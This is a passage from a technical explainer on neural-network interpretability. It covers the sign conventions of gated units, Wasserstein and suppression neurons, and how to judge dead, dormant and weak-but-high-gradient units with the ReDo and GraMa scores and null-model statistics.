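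|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |

In the last row, two negative factors give a positive activation. A gate with a negative sum, usually called closed, still passes a small fraction of the linear input with its sign reversed. Swish never falls below −0.278, so this fraction is at most 28%.

The sign of the activation is also partly a convention here. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out changes the sign of every activation but not what the unit adds to the residual stream. So if a unit is negative for French text, we can't tell what effect it has there without also knowing the direction of w_out.

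### The "again" unit

Tools that show only a unit's strongest activations can miss what happens when the gate is closed. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool that separates the four sign combinations. They ran OLMo-7B-0424 on about 20 million tokens of its training text and recorded, for each unit, how often each combination occurred and the 16 most extreme examples of each.

Unit 9634 in the last layer is an example. Its output vector points towards the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely as the next token. Both of its input vectors point away from "again", which suggests that its gate and linear inputs should usually have the same sign. But 67.7% of activations combined an open gate with a negative linear input. In the strongest of these cases, the unit made "again" less likely, and the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or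 "instead".

Both factors were negative 17.34% of the time, and this combination was the easiest to interpret. In many of its strongest examples, "again" was the correct or a plausible next token, as after "once", and the unit made it more likely. These activations reached at most 1.58, while the extremes with an open gate were 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of the unit's most extreme activations would have left them out.

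The sign of the same unit's activations can also easily mislead, because it depends on the signs chosen for w_in and w_out. An earlier paper, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), described the activations after "once" as negative because it used the opposite signs for both. The unit's behaviour is the same in both descriptions.

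This is a case study of one unit, which the researchers chose partly because they expected it to be interpretable. They inferred its effect on "again" from the weights and did not switch the unit off to see whether the predictions changed.

### Comparing a unit's input and output directions

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) sort gated units by how their output vector, w_out, relates to their two input vectors, w_gate and w_in. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They count a cosine as different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which gives six classes. The sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out doesn't matter, because one can reverse w_out and w_in together without changing the unit's output.

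| Cosine of w_in and w_out | w_out lies along w_gate | w_out does not lie along w_gate |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| in between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment unit adds to the direction it detects, and a depletion unit removes some of it. In the conditional classes, the gate responds to a different direction. For example, a conditional enrichment unit might strengthen the prediction "review" only where the model predicts a verb. A proportional-change unit adds or subtracts its gate direction, depending on the linear input. An orthogonal-output unit writes a direction that neither of its inputs detects.

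In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of units belonged to the first five classes, and up to 50% did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these, or at least a fifth of all units in the model, were conditional enrichment units. All 12 models in the study had the same broad pattern, with mostly conditional enrichment in the early-middle layers and a shift towards depletion in the last ones. The proportions depend on the cut-off of 0.5, which the researchers call permissive, and few units come close to the ideal cases.

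These class names describe what a unit does when its gate is open. When the gate sum is slightly negative, a conditional enrichment unit removes the direction it would otherwise strengthen, and a conditional depletion unit strengthens the direction it would otherwise remove. This reversal is common. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured ten gated models and found that 62 to 83% of gates were closed at any given token.

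Each closed gate has a small effect, but the effects add up. In the table of sign combinations, a linear input of 3 gives an activation of 5.28 through the open gate and −0.81 through the closed one. If w_out points along w_in, the closed unit subtracts a little of the direction it detected. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that, on average over directions, the next gated MLP cancels 15 to 46% of what an earlier layer added to the residual stream. Individual directions vary widely, and between a fifth and a third of them grow instead.

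In Qwen2.5-0.5B, what one layer added tended to point slightly against what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine of −0.184. To test the cause, researchers trained the model further while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. The average cosine rose to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with an unchanged function. The modified model also became slightly worse at predicting text.

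In a gated model, a unit that subtracts a concept's direction may be a negative detector for that concept, or it may only be contributing to a general damping of most directions. To show that the unit has a special relation to the concept, a researcher has to compare the concept with others of similar strength.

### Wasserstein neurons

Negative values can nevertheless matter a lot in particular units. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied units whose pre-activations are distributed very differently from a bell curve. To find these units, they ran a model on Wikipedia text, rescaled each unit's pre-activations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculated the Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve. In its simplest version, this distance is the average amount the values must move to turn one distribution into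 the other. A unit with half its values at −1 and half at 1 would score 0.54, and a perfect bell curve would score 0. The researchers call the highest-scoring units Wasserstein neurons.

Such units tend to produce very different values for similar inputs. To measure this, the researchers took random pairs of tokens and divided the difference between a unit's two pre-activations by the difference between the two input vectors. In every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of units by this ratio largely overlapped with the top 1% by Wasserstein distance.

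The main experiment set to zero every negative pre-activation in the top 1% of units in each layer. One control did the same to an equal number of random units. Another did it to the units with the lowest Wasserstein distances, adding more units until the model predicted ordinary text as badly as in the main experiment. This required 20 to 50% of the units in each layer, depending on the model.

The researchers then tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, one grammatical and one not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP is a broad set of 67,000 such pairs. TSE has about 350,000, covering subject-verb agreement, words like "himself", and words like "ever" that need a negative context.

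| Model and test | Unchanged | Top 1% | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance on TSE but lost only about four to five percentage points on the broader BLiMP. On eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, Llama lost an average of about 4 points from the main intervention and 11 from the matched control. Kong and colleagues conclude that these negative values are especially important for syntax. The evidence is good in Llama but weaker in Qwen, which lost about 2.0 points on the eight tests from the main intervention and 1.7 from the matched control.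 The main intervention also did more harm to Qwen's grammar than the control did, and the difference there was greater.

The general damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan describe probably doesn't explain the result for Llama and Mistral. The matched control switched off the negative values of far more units, so it should have removed more of the damping, but it left grammar almost intact.

Another intervention reversed the sign of the negative activations but kept their size. Doing this to the top 2% of units in Llama raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.50 to 2,277. The researchers take this as evidence that the sign itself carries information. However, some of the damage may have occurred because later layers never received such values in training.

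A unit can separate two tokens even when both give negative pre-activations. In the ungated model Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues examined the ten token pairs that one unit separated most relative to their similarity, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative but differed in size. Pythia uses GELU, which turns −3 into −0.004 and −1 into −0.16, so later layers can still distinguish them.

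These results do not show that Wasserstein neurons are negative detectors. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the experiment sets negative gate sums to zero, which removes both lower rows of the table of sign combinations, including the one with a positive activation. It shows that these models use the values that pass through when the gate sum is negative, but not which concept lowers a given unit. Some units are promising candidates for testing this, such as one in Pythia that separates "and" from many other tokens.

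### Units that make certain words less likely

"Suppression" has a second meaning in research on language models. Besides a concept suppressing a unit, as spaniels suppress unit B in the invented table, it can mean a unit suppressing words by making them less likely as the next token.

To choose the next token, a language model compares the final residual stream with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and gives each token a score called a logit. Ignoring a rescaling step just before this, a unit directly changes a token's logit by

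activation × (w_out · token vector)

If the activation is 2 and w_out · token vector is −0.5, the logit falls by 1, which cuts the token's odds to about 37% of what they were.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, defined suppression neurons using the cosine between a unit's output vector and every token vector. For most tokens the cosine is close to zero. A unit is a prediction neuron if a small group of tokens stands out with positive values, and a suppression neuron if the group's values are negative. In five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, with a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The results for five Pythia models were largely the same.

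Gurnee and colleagues also noted that suppression neurons seem to activate when the next token plausibly belongs to the set they suppress but might not. Such a neuron is highly active when the concept is relevant, so it responds to input much as a concept detector does. A unit that has low activation on French text and otherwise raises the logits of English words is a negative detector for French, but not a suppression neuron.

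Later work limits what one can conclude from the output vector alone. In a gated model, a unit with a negative activation promotes the tokens it would suppress with a positive one. Gerstner and Schütze describe a unit in OLMo-7B that makes "when" more likely if its activation is negative and less likely if it is positive. They also found that depletion units in gated models are mostly in late layers, whereas in GPT-2 the units that write against their own input are mostly in early ones. Findings about older models may therefore not apply to gated models.

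The direct effect on logits also leaves out what later layers do with a unit's output. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained ungated models with up to 405 million parameters. In the largest, 83% of units had an output pointing against the direction that activated them, compared with half before training. Most units acted through units in later layers, and only a few, mainly in the last layers, visibly changed the logits. So a unit in the middle of a network can have an output vector that points away from a group of words without making those words less likely.

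*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that switching off the units that recur across separately trained models changed predictions, while switching off all the others had little effect. But the recurring units include several kinds, so the experiment does not show what suppression neurons contribute.

### What to record before calling a unit negative

In a language model, the label "negative" is ambiguous unless the researcher adds these points to the record kept for any unit:

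- the activation function, and the text on which the unit was measured;
- which value was negative: the pre-activation, the gate sum, the linear input or the final activation;
- which way w_out points, since reversing it together with w_in changes the sign of the activation;
- for a gated unit, how often each of the four sign combinations occurs, with examples of each;
- how the value changes when the concept is added to a text that otherwise stays the same, compared with adding other concepts;
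- which tokens become more or less likely when someone changes the unit's activation, measured at the model's output.

The fifth item is needed to call the unit a negative detector, and the last to say that it suppresses words.

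## Judging units with weak activations and strong gradients

For some units, no concept makes much difference, because their activations are small on almost every input. Unit C in the table of invented units is an example, and it also has by far the largest gradient, 0.90. One might conclude that unit C does little for the network so far and that training will soon change it. But the same figures have other explanations, and a plot of average activations would show several quite different kinds of unit near zero:

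| Kind of unit | Highest activation | Inputs on which it fires | Gradient for its incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | zero | none | zero |
| Dormant | usually low | any number | any size |
| Rare but strong | high | very few | zero except on those few inputs |
| Always weak, with large gradients | low | often many | large |

A unit is called "dormant" whenever its average activation is below a cut-off. Every dead unit is therefore dormant, and units that fire rarely or weakly may be too.

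### Dead or only rare?

A researcher can only test whether a unit is dead on a limited number of inputs. If the unit fires on a fraction p of all inputs, the probability that it stays silent on n random ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a ReLU unit counted as dead if it output zero on all of 2,000 random images. Up to 25% of the network's units were dead after it had trained on 800 handwritten-digit tasks in sequence. A sample of 2,000 images is large enough for ten digits, but a unit that fired for only one of 1,000 equally common ImageNet classes would have a 14% chance of looking dead on 2,000 random photographs.

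The problem is worse for text, which contains far more rare patterns. A unit that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of staying silent over 8,192 tokens, but almost none over a million. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that counts from a single batch often mark rare features as dead. (A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned items.) The paper therefore counts over 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens, and also reports how many units come back:

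recovery rate = silent units that fire in the next window / all silent units

If 200 units are silent in one window and 30 of them fire in the next, the recovery rate is 15%.

Some language models appear to have many dead units. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of units never fired on a large, varied collection of text. The researchers leave open whether these units can never fire or respond to patterns too rare to have come up. In the layers with the most silent units, the remaining units also fired most rarely, as one would expect if many of the silent units respond to even rarer patterns. In *Sharing Matters* (2024), fewer than 10% of the units that were inactive on one example stayed inactive on every example of a fact-recall task.

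The stage of training matters too. According to *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024), a unit that is silent over 8,192 tokens very early in training may still turn on. Slightly later, the same silence is strong evidence that removing the unit won't hurt the model's performance. Removing an equal share of random units made performance collapse.

These counts suit ReLU, which gives exact zeros. Units with GELU or Swish almost never output exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold, and the count depends on that choice.

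### Why units die and seldom recover

Since ReLU blocks the gradient of a unit that is off, a unit that is off for every input stops learning and can recover only if its inputs change. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) followed the 3,904 filters of a ResNet-18 while it learned to classify small photographs. They counted a filter as inactive if the size of its activation stayed below 0.01. The number of inactive filters jumped early in training, and few recovered.

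The researchers' explanation is that noise in training moves the weights of active units but not those of dead units, which are always off. The noise arises because each training step uses a random batch of examples. It can push an active unit's weights until the unit is dead, and then the unit's gradient and the noise both stop. To test this, the researchers trained small networks on 10,000 images of digits. Using only the noise from the batches left about as many units dead as normal training did. Artificial noise that also moved the weights of dead units left far fewer dead.

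A unit is also more likely to die if its inputs lie far from zero. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, measures this with the offset, which is the distance from zero to the centre of the inputs, divided by their spread. If the offset is large, the boundary between "on" and "off" usually misses all the inputs, so the unit is on for all of them or off for all of them. Norton trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a score, to play Atari games. The agents' first layers had fixed random weights. In Pong, where most of the screen is a constant background, the median offset of these layers' outputs was 27.54, and only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the next layer stayed alive. After Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 stayed alive.

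Large training steps can also kill units. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, raised one unit's learning rate for part of training, and the unit usually stayed dead for the rest.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues use dying units to make networks smaller. Their method adds noise to live units only, applies a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, and removes dead units every 1,000 steps. On ImageNet, a full ResNet-50 reached 74.98% accuracy. With about 80% of its weights removed, it reached 71.52%, against 68.67% for the best other method that removes whole units. Training took 19% less time than for the full network. The method's advantage depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With Adam, it did better than the other methods at high compression, but with a simpler optimiser it did about as well on ResNet-18 and worse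 on VGG-16.

Others regard dead units as a waste. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), researchers used a penalty to make most activations zero so that the model would run faster. At the penalty strength they recommend, more than 30% of units were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. The researchers suggest that preventing this could improve the model.

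### The dormancy score

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score that also catches units that are weak without being dead:

s = average |activation| of the unit / average of this value over the layer

A unit is dormant if s is at or below a threshold. Suppose the four invented units make up a whole layer and the five classes are equally common. Their average activations are 1.40 for unit A, 1.88 for B, 0.028 for C and 1.54 for D, so the layer's average is 1.212. Unit C scores 0.028/1.212 = 0.023. Sokar and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1 in different experiments, so unit C would be dormant in two of the three. (They write that the scores in a layer add up to 1. By their formula the scores average 1, so a threshold of 0.1 means a tenth of the layer's average.)

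The score does not distinguish units that fire weakly from units that fire rarely. A unit that has an activation of 20 on one image in 1,000 and zero otherwise has an average of 0.02, so it would score even lower than unit C. Recording each unit's highest activation and the share of inputs on which it fires distinguishes the two.

Sokar and colleagues found that the percentage of dormant units in DQN, an agent that plays Atari games, rose steadily throughout training. They suspected that moving targets were the cause, since DQN learns to match estimates that it keeps revising. In an image classifier, the percentage fell during training with fixed labels and jumped each time the researchers shuffled the labels. In an agent that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, the percentage still rose with the usual moving targets but fell with fixed ones. This is good evidence that changing targets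 matter more than changing inputs.

They also found that dormant units tended to stay dormant, and that removing them during training did not harm the agent. These analyses used a threshold of 0, so they covered only dead units. Removing a unit that outputs zero cannot change the network's output at that moment, so the test shows only that the agent did not need the unit later. It does not show whether an agent needs a weak unit such as C.

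The proposed remedy, ReDo, regularly gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. With a threshold of 0.1, ReDo improved DQN's scores over 17 games, especially when the agent trained more often on each piece of experience. Resetting random units or the most active units instead of dormant ones made performance collapse. Doubling or quadrupling the network's width left the percentage of dormant units about the same.

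### Does a high count mean that a network learns badly?

Researchers use the number of dead or dormant units as a sign that a network is losing plasticity, its ability to keep learning. Sokar and colleagues found that a trained DQN with many dormant units was worse at learning to imitate a good agent than a new network was, but the two networks also differed in many other ways.

The evidence that inactive units cause loss of plasticity is mixed. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several proposed causes, including the number of units stuck in a flat part of their activation function, and found no robust causal link for any of them. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) concludes that neither dormant units nor shrinking gradients explain the loss in every setting tested. By contrast, *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity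 in Continual Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between the share of dead units and final accuracy, compared with −0.11 for the size of the network's gradients. Dead units thus account for about 26% of the variation in accuracy and gradient size for about 1%.

The number of live units can be a misleading measure of performance, as in Norton's agents. One agent with only three live units scored 18.8 out of a maximum of 21 in Pong, although it took much longer than usual to train. In Breakout, a lower learning rate for the layer kept more units alive, but the agents scored worse, perhaps because they learned more slowly.

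A network can also lose capacity without any dead units. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) describes "zombie units", which pass on gradients normally but have become effectively linear, such as a ReLU unit that is on for every input. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) also describe units that duplicate each other. Ordinary training does not undo this duplication.

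### How a weak unit gets a strong gradient

The earlier example of a unit with an activation of 0.03 and a gradient of 0.90 shows how the two can go together. With several outgoing weights, the chain rule gives the gradient for the unit's activation as

g = Σ vₖδₖ

where vₖ is an outgoing weight and δₖ is the gradient for the pre-activation it leads to. The unit's own activation is not part of this sum, so a small activation directly slows only the outgoing weights. Large outgoing weights increase g, and with it the gradients for the incoming weights. If the outgoing weight in the example were 0.018 instead of 1.8, g would be only 0.009. A weak unit therefore needs large outgoing weights, or large gradients in the next layer, to have a strong gradient itself. If its incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero, all of its weights change slowly. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual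 Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) cites earlier work that calls such units "mutually frozen".

One training step can greatly change a unit with a small activation and a large gradient. With an incoming value of 2, the gradient for the incoming weight is 1.80. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.018, so the pre-activation falls by 2 × 0.018 = 0.036. This takes it from 0.03 to −0.006 and switches the unit off for this image. If the gradient had the opposite sign, the activation would more than double, to 0.066. So a unit whose gradients agree from image to image should soon grow stronger or die. If a unit stays weak through much of training while its gradients remain large, those gradients probably differ in sign from image to image.

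### The GraMa score

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed a score, GraMa, that has the same form as the dormancy score but uses gradients:

G = average |gradient| of the unit / average of this value over the layer

The average gradients of the four invented units are 0.05, 0.07, 0.90 and 0.06, with a mean of 0.27. Unit C scores 0.90/0.27 = 3.3 and unit A scores 0.05/0.27 = 0.19. Liu and colleagues usually count a unit as inactive if its score is 0.01 or below, so all four units are active and unit C is the most active. ReDo with a threshold of 0.1, however, would reset unit C.

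They prove that a ReLU unit with a dormancy score of zero also has a GraMa score of zero, and conclude that in simple ReLU networks GraMa identifies every unit that the dormancy score does. But their formula uses the gradient with respect to the activation, which can be nonzero in a dead unit. In the example above, g is 0.90 whether the activation is 0.03 or 0. The proof multiplies by the slope of ReLU, so it holds for the gradient with respect to the pre-activation or the incoming weights. It also covers only a dormancy score of exactly zero, and the two scores can disagree completely about a weak unit, as unit C shows.

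GraMa can also miss a unit's ability to learn. Right after a reset, the unit's outgoing weights are zero, so g is zero too. But if the unit fires strongly, its outgoing weights have a gradient and start to grow at the next step.

### The same network at a different scale

Both scores depend on how a unit's strength is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights, and this division can change without any effect on what the network computes. Suppose someone divides a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weights by 10. ReLU gives a tenth of the output for a tenth of the input, so the two changes cancel:

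| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Contribution to the next unit | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gradient for the activation | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Gradient for an incoming weight (incoming value 2) | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| Gradient for the outgoing weight | 0.15 | 0.015 |

After this rescaling, an unremarkable unit looks just like unit C, although the network still gives the same output for every input. The unit's dormancy score is about ten times lower and its GraMa score about ten times higher. Sokar and colleagues expect weak units to affect the output less than strong ones, which is true only if their outgoing weights are of similar size. Rescaling unit A by a factor of 20 would lower its dormancy score to 0.08, and ReDo with a threshold of 0.1 would then reset it, even though it is a working car detector.

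The product of activation and gradient stays the same, and it estimates how much setting the activation to zero on that input would lower the loss, as long as the change is small. Evci uses a related estimate, (average activation − activation) × gradient, for the effect of replacing the activation with its average. He calls a unit dead if this replacement barely raises the loss, so his term includes units that are constantly on. Multiplying the averages in the invented table gives about 0.07 for unit A, 0.13 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.09 for D. By this rough measure unit C matters least, and neither its activation nor its gradient is unusually strong.

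The rescaling is exact for ReLU. If a normalisation step comes directly before the ReLU, one has to divide the unit's scale and shift in that step instead of its incoming weights. The rescaling does not work for GELU or Swish, because scaling their input does not scale their output by the same factor. In a gated unit, one can divide the weights of the linear input and leave the gate unchanged.

Scale still affects further training. In the table, the incoming weights became ten times smaller and their gradients ten times larger, so a step of plain gradient descent changes the weights 100 times as much relative to their size. With Adam, which largely ignores gradient size, the factor is about 10. A high GraMa score may therefore predict that a unit's incoming weights will change quickly, even though it does not measure what the unit contributes now.

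### Resetting units by their gradients

Liu and colleagues tested GraMa on agents with more complex networks than DQN. Their main example is BRO-net, which controls simulated bodies and has normalisation layers and skip connections. They trained it to make a simulated dog walk, and ranked its units by activation and by gradient. ReDo missed many units with weak gradients and reset many that had weak activations but strong gradients. They call these resets a mistake, because such units can still learn.

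They then compared ReDo with ReGraMa, which resets units that have low GraMa scores. In the table, 1 is the score of BRO-net without resets, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Task | ReGraMa | ReDo |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, stand | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Humanoid, run | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Dog, stand | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Dog, walk | 1.08 | 0.94 |

ReGraMa did better on all four tasks, but there were only three runs, and the difference for the standing humanoid is smaller than the variation between runs. The paper claims that ReGraMa beat every competing method on these tasks, but another reset method scored 1.09 on the walking dog. The official version of ReGraMa also resets inactive parameters in the normalisation layers. The paper doesn't say whether ReDo did the same, so part of the advantage may come from those resets.

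The pattern was similar in two other agents, SAC and DACER, which generates its actions with a diffusion model. In SAC, ReDo worked well with ReLU, but with tanh or sigmoid (which maps every pre-activation to a value between 0 and 1) it sometimes did worse than no resets. In a plain ReLU classifier that learned new categories over time, ReDo and ReGraMa worked equally well.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that activation-based counts pick the wrong units to reset in networks with normalisation, several branches or activation functions other than ReLU. Such counts seem adequate in simple ReLU networks. The evidence that units with weak activations and strong gradients are valuable is less direct. ReDo's poor results suggest that resetting these units does harm, but the results may also be due to its failure to reset units with weak gradients. Liu and colleagues followed 1,000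 units with weak gradients and found that none recovered, but they did not follow the units with weak activations and strong gradients.

### Four explanations for the same figures

Researchers have hardly studied units with weak activations and strong gradients as a separate kind. Liu and colleagues treat them as one quadrant of a chart they use to explain why ReDo fails. None of the other works on dead or dormant units discussed here gives them a role comparable to that of a concept detector. The arithmetic above and a few studies of gradients in single units suggest four explanations.

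A useful first check is to compare the average gradient with the average size of the gradient:

R = |average of g| / average of |g|

R is 1 if the gradient has the same sign on every example and 0 if the gradients cancel out. Rescaling the unit does not change R. The invented table gives only the average gradient size, 0.90, so unit C's R could be anything from 0 to 1. R also has to be computed over enough examples, because random signs alone usually give a value above 0, typically about 0.03 for 1,000 gradients of equal size.

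| Explanation | Expected R | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Training is still recruiting the unit | close to 1 | its activation rises at later checkpoints |
| The unit is small in scale | any value | its gradient is ordinary after rescaling |
| Examples pull it in opposite directions | close to 0 | each example keeps the same sign across checkpoints |
| The gradient is noisy | close to 0 | the sign for the same example keeps changing |

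The scale check multiplies unit C's incoming weights and bias by 43, which raises its average activation to 1.21, the layer's original average. Dividing its outgoing weights by 43 lowers its gradient to 0.02, less than half that of any other unit in the layer. This explanation and one of the others can both be true, since a unit may be small in scale and also still growing.

A low R is common and does not by itself mean that a unit is stuck. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, trained small networks to recognise digits and recorded the gradients of single units on 30,000 images, 2,350 times during training. In the six random units they show, the sign of the gradient never changed for most images. The gradient pushed the activation up for about half of the images and down for the other half. The pre-activations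 for the two groups moved apart during training, so the opposing gradients were training the units to separate the groups.

Whether a unit can learn from opposing gradients depends on its inputs. Suppose one image gives a unit the inputs (1, 0) and a gradient of −0.9, and another gives it (0, 1) and a gradient of +0.9. R is 0 for the activation, but the first incoming weight has an average gradient of −0.45 and the second +0.45, so the unit learns to respond to the first image only. If both images instead give the inputs (1, 1), each weight's gradients cancel and the unit does not change. R is therefore worth calculating for the incoming weights as well.

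In *Delve into Neural Activations*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues trained networks with one input, ten hidden units and one output to reproduce a curve. In the worst case, with sigmoid units, almost every unit got stuck giving the same output for every input. The gradients from individual inputs were not zero, but they cancelled each other out. ReLU networks did better, which the researchers attribute to ReLU units ignoring the inputs for which they are off, so that fewer gradients cancel.

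This supports the idea that a unit can have large gradients and still not change, but those units were constant and not necessarily weak. Gradients also cancel in units that have finished learning, because the average gradient approaches zero whenever training settles. Telling stuck units from trained ones requires looking at their activations. A stuck unit gives nearly the same value for every input. Unit C's average is twice as high for cars as for setters, and rescaling the unit would not change that ratio.

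## Ruling out chance and selection

Unit C's higher average for cars might mean that it is a weak car detector, or it might be luck, since comparing many units with many concepts will produce some differences like this by chance. To judge a label, a researcher needs to compare how well it fits with how well the labels from the same search fit where no learned specialisation can exist, such as in an untrained network. Researchers call this comparison a null model.

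### How a search produces specialists

Comparing each of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 with each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 2,048,000 comparisons. A result's p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, and by the usual standard a result is significant if its p-value is at most 5%. If no unit had any connection to any class, about 102,400 comparisons would be significant, an average of 50 per unit, and every unit would get a label.

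Reporting only the best class for each unit favours scores that are high by chance. If scores are measured in standard errors, the highest of 1,000 independent chance scores is about 3.2 on average, and the highest of 2,048,000 is about 5.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons:

0.05 / 2,048,000 ≈ 0.000000024

This keeps the probability of even one false positive in the whole search below 5%, but it makes the test less sensitive. A difference now has to reach about 5.5 standard errors instead of 1.6, so confirming an effect of the same size takes about 11 times as many images. A researcher who can accept some false labels can instead limit the share of labels that are false. For example, if 5,000 comparisons have p-values below 0.000122 and chance would account for about 250 of them, roughly 5% of the 5,000 labels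 are probably false.

The number of comparisons has to include everything the researcher tried. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* scored each unit against 1,825 concepts, which makes 934,400 combinations for a layer of 512 units. Logical formulas add far more, because 1,000 concepts can form 1,998,000 formulas of the types "A OR B", "A AND B" and "A AND NOT B", or about 4.1 billion combinations with 2,048 units. The usual search tries only the most promising of these, but it still picks the best fit from a very large set. Trying several activation thresholds multiplies the number again.

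### Why significance is not enough

With enough images, even a trivial effect passes the Bonferroni threshold. Suppose a concept raises a unit's average activation by a twentieth of a standard deviation. With 50,000 images of the concept and 50,000 others, the difference is 7.9 standard errors. Yet if the activations follow bell curves, the AUC is only 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

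Significance tests detect any association, and an untrained network can have real ones. A unit whose random weights happen to make it respond to green will respond more to golf courses than to snow. This association will reappear on new photographs, so it is not due to a lucky choice of images, but the network has not learned it.

Coherent top images are weak evidence for the same reason. Take a unit with random weights and no bias, whose pre-activation is z = w · x, where x is an image with the average image subtracted. If the weights come from a bell curve and two images x and x′ have the same overall strength, then across random choices of weights

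correlation of z(x) and z(x′) = cosine of the angle between x and x′

Suppose the cosine is 0.9 and the first image has a pre-activation 3 standard deviations above average. The second image's expected pre-activation is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 standard deviations above average. Its pre-activation has a 95% chance of exceeding 2 standard deviations, compared with 2.3% for an unrelated image. The images that most activate a random unit therefore often resemble each other, and a person can easily name what they share. Later layers of an untrained network distort these similarities but usually preserve some of them.

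### What each comparison removes

No single comparison rules out every alternative. The first four rows of the table are null models, and the last two repeat the study under new conditions.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels shuffled among the images | the network and its activations | any link between the unit and the concept |
| Network trained on shuffled class labels | the architecture, images and training method | whatever depends on correct labels |
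| Untrained network | the architecture and images | everything learned |
| Random directions or rotated axes | the information in the layer | the special status of single units |
| Retraining from new random weights | the data and the task | accidents of one training run |
| New images | the unit and its label | luck in choosing the label |

To test whether a unit's match with a concept could be due to chance, the researcher keeps the recorded activations and randomly reassigns the concept labels to other images. It is best to keep each image's labels together, so that concepts that often occur together still do. After each shuffle, the researcher repeats the whole search, including the choice of threshold and concept, and records the highest score. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a highest score at least as good as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. This needs no separate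 correction for the number of concepts, because each shuffle repeats the search over all of them. To cover a whole layer, the researcher records the highest score over all its units. The test rules out only chance, so a unit that responds to green would still pass as a "golf course" detector.

Training a network on shuffled class labels answers a different question, namely whether specialisation needs labels that make sense. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, replaced between 0 and 100% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with random ones. The networks still learned to classify almost all of their training images "correctly". For each class, the researchers ranked the units of a late layer by their total activation on that class. They removed the units one at a time, starting with the most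 active, until accuracy on the class fell to chance. Then they started again from the least active unit and noted when accuracy peaked. They combined the two counts:

ζ = (n₀ + M − n₀ʳ) / 2M

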